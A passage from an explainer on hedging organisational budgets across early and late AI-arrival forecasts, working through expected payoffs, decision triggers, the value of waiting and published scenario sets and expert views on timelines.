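An organisation does not have to set its budget in a single irreversible decision. The answer to the earlier question of whether OpenAI's agents will succeed on 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks by the end of 2027 would change the combined forecast. With A and D weighted equally, a yes has a 30% chance and would raise the forecast from 32.5% to 71%, while a no would lower it to 16%.

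With proportional returns, an organisation that commits now should choose the late plan and expect 4.05. An organisation that can wait would switch to the early plan after a yes and choose the late plan after a no, for an expected payoff of

0.30 × 7.08 + 0.70 × 5.04 = 5.65.

Waiting is therefore worth up to 1.6. It remains worthwhile as long as the delay reduces both plans' value by less than 28%. If the answer could move the forecast only to 30% or 36%, waiting would be worth nothing, because the organisation would choose the late plan either way.

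Doing nothing is rarely the best way to wait, because the event might happen before the end of 2027 or the early plan might take more than a year to set up. The organisation could spend a tenth of its budget now on preparations that keep both plans available, such as negotiating contracts, training a few specialists and drafting emergency rules. If these preparations work and the remaining 90% of the budget buys 90% of the value, the expected payoff is 5.1, still well above 4.05.

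Which steps to take first depends on what the organisation can postpone. Delaney argues that switching from plans for early arrival to plans for late arrival is easier than the reverse, since slow progress leaves time to reconsider. This favours preparing for early arrival first. The exception is work whose stages must follow one another over many years, such as building a professional community or negotiating some international agreements. An organisation that waits until 2029 to begin a ten-year programme of this kind cannot recover the lost years by spending more.

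An organisation can commit to acting on this reasoning by setting a trigger, which consists of an indicator, a threshold, a date for checking the result, and the action to take if the threshold is met. For example, it might agree in advance to move all uncommitted money to the early plan if OpenAI's published success rate reaches 80% by 31 December 2027.

The threshold for starting the early plan has to leave enough time to set it up. Suppose setup takes nine months and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. Task length will grow almost fivefold during setup, so if the organisation needs the plan in place when AI can complete 100-hour tasks, the threshold should be about 21 hours. The organisation should also allow for unscheduled reviews. METR's November report surprised forecasters who had been watching other measures, and a fixed list of triggers might have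 missed it.

Some decision rules are hard to combine with triggers. An organisation that uses minimax regret may choose a sensible contingency plan, then find when the trigger is met that a different action is now best under the same rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out conditions for a version of minimax regret designed to keep plans consistent as evidence arrives. An organisation that maximises expected value avoids these reversals if it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

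### Does action matter more if AI comes early?

In the budget example, the early plan is worth funding at a probability well below 50% because it is worth 10 and the late plan only 6. People who work on AI risk often defend valuing early plans more highly, and Delaney lists several reasons. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. It is also easier to predict what AI will look like in two years than in twenty. And if catastrophe is likely mainly when AI arrives unexpectedly early, people trying to prevent it should concentrate on early dates.

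Longer timelines may also deserve weight because they give people more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It puts the past annual growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10–25%. If resources kept growing at that rate, they would be two to six times as large after eight years.

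Forethought also estimates that, if AI systems do not take control from people, the future is worth 30–50% more if arrival is around 2035 than if it is by 2027, partly because very early arrival carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought describes its methods as rough.

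Applying that adjustment would reverse the organisation's decision under the linear pool. If the late plan's value rises by 30–50%, from 6 to between 7.8 and 9, the probability of early arrival must be at least 44–47% to justify the early plan. This assumes that the original values did not already include the adjustment. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can act immediately probably have more influence if AI comes early, while funders probably have more if it comes later, because they will have time to spend large sums well. Forethought also favours preparing for arrival after ten years or more when the goal is to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

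Delaney thinks the arguments for early action are slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening. An organisation that does this should not also raise the value it assigns to the early plan for the same reasons, since that would count them twice. It also should not raise the probability in its forecast, because a high payoff can justify acting on a 20% chance without making the event more likely.

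The assumption that each plan is worth nothing in the other case also needs testing, because a small amount of leftover value can matter more than the choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished research can still be valuable if AI arrives early, because people can direct capable AI systems to continue it. If the late plan were worth 2 in that case, the break-even probability would rise from 37.5% to 43%, and the late plan would be better under both pooled forecasts. If instead the early plan were worth 2 when AI arrived late, perhaps because its staff could move to other work, the break-even probability would fall to 29%, and the early plan would be better under both.

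### How organisations hedge in practice

Published examples mostly describe scenarios and principles, and rarely show how much money goes to each scenario. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement by an AI company, described a "portfolio approach" to research across three scenarios, in which making AI safe is fairly easy, difficult but achievable, or essentially impossible. Anthropic aimed to develop safety techniques that would matter most in the middle scenario, while improving its ability to detect the worst one. It called its plans short-term bets that it was prepared to change.

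That portfolio hedged against uncertainty about how difficult safety would be, not about when powerful AI would arrive. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists, which is a weakness for any plan that relies on triggers. It therefore proposed assuming that the worst scenario remained possible until there was sufficient evidence against it.

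Governments have tended to test policies against scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has two scenarios in which AI progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it accelerates sharply. They combine different assumptions about six uncertainties, including security, adoption and international cooperation. Policy teams can ask how a proposal would perform in each scenario and what they would have to change.

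The office deliberately gives no probabilities and says that the real future will contain elements of several scenarios. This avoids false precision, but a department deciding how much to spend still has to weigh the scenarios somehow. If it treats all five as equally likely, it gives sharp acceleration a 20% chance only because one scenario describes it instead of two. If it funds only policies that do well in every scenario, it comes close to a worst-case rule.

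Two other scenario sets cover a similar range. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, has four scenarios, from slower to faster progress. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. A department could test the same budget against all three sets to see whether its preferred plan depends on one group's choice of scenarios.

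The philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader case for planning across many dates. His *Broad Timelines* gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of transformative AI, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, reports that Ord's median is 2038 and that he advises governments to hedge against early arrival while also building institutions that may take many years. But the same interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists as a mistake choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact. Ord's portfolio is therefore closer to the mixture of plans that diminishing returns produce than to one chosen by minimax regret.

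Mowshowitz wants plans to survive both an early and a late arrival. He points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the arrival date. Spending the whole budget on either plan in the example fails this test, because one outcome leaves the organisation with nothing.

The organisation can apply this argument by requiring a minimum payoff, say 2, whichever outcome occurs. With proportional returns, the early plan's share must then be between 20% and 67%. Within those limits, the expected payoff is highest at 67% under the linear pool's forecast and at 20% under the logarithmic pool's. The requirement lowers the expected payoff by less than 2% under the linear pool's forecast and by about 4% under the logarithmic pool's. The organisation still uses the forecasts to choose the share, but limits the damage if they are wrong.

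Hedging helps only if the plans would work. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. If the early plan is worth 5 instead of 10, the event needs a probability of at least 55% to justify funding the plan under proportional returns. Of the four forecasters, only A gives the event a probability that high. The organisation might then do better to spend money on finding an early plan that works, or on measures that delay the event.
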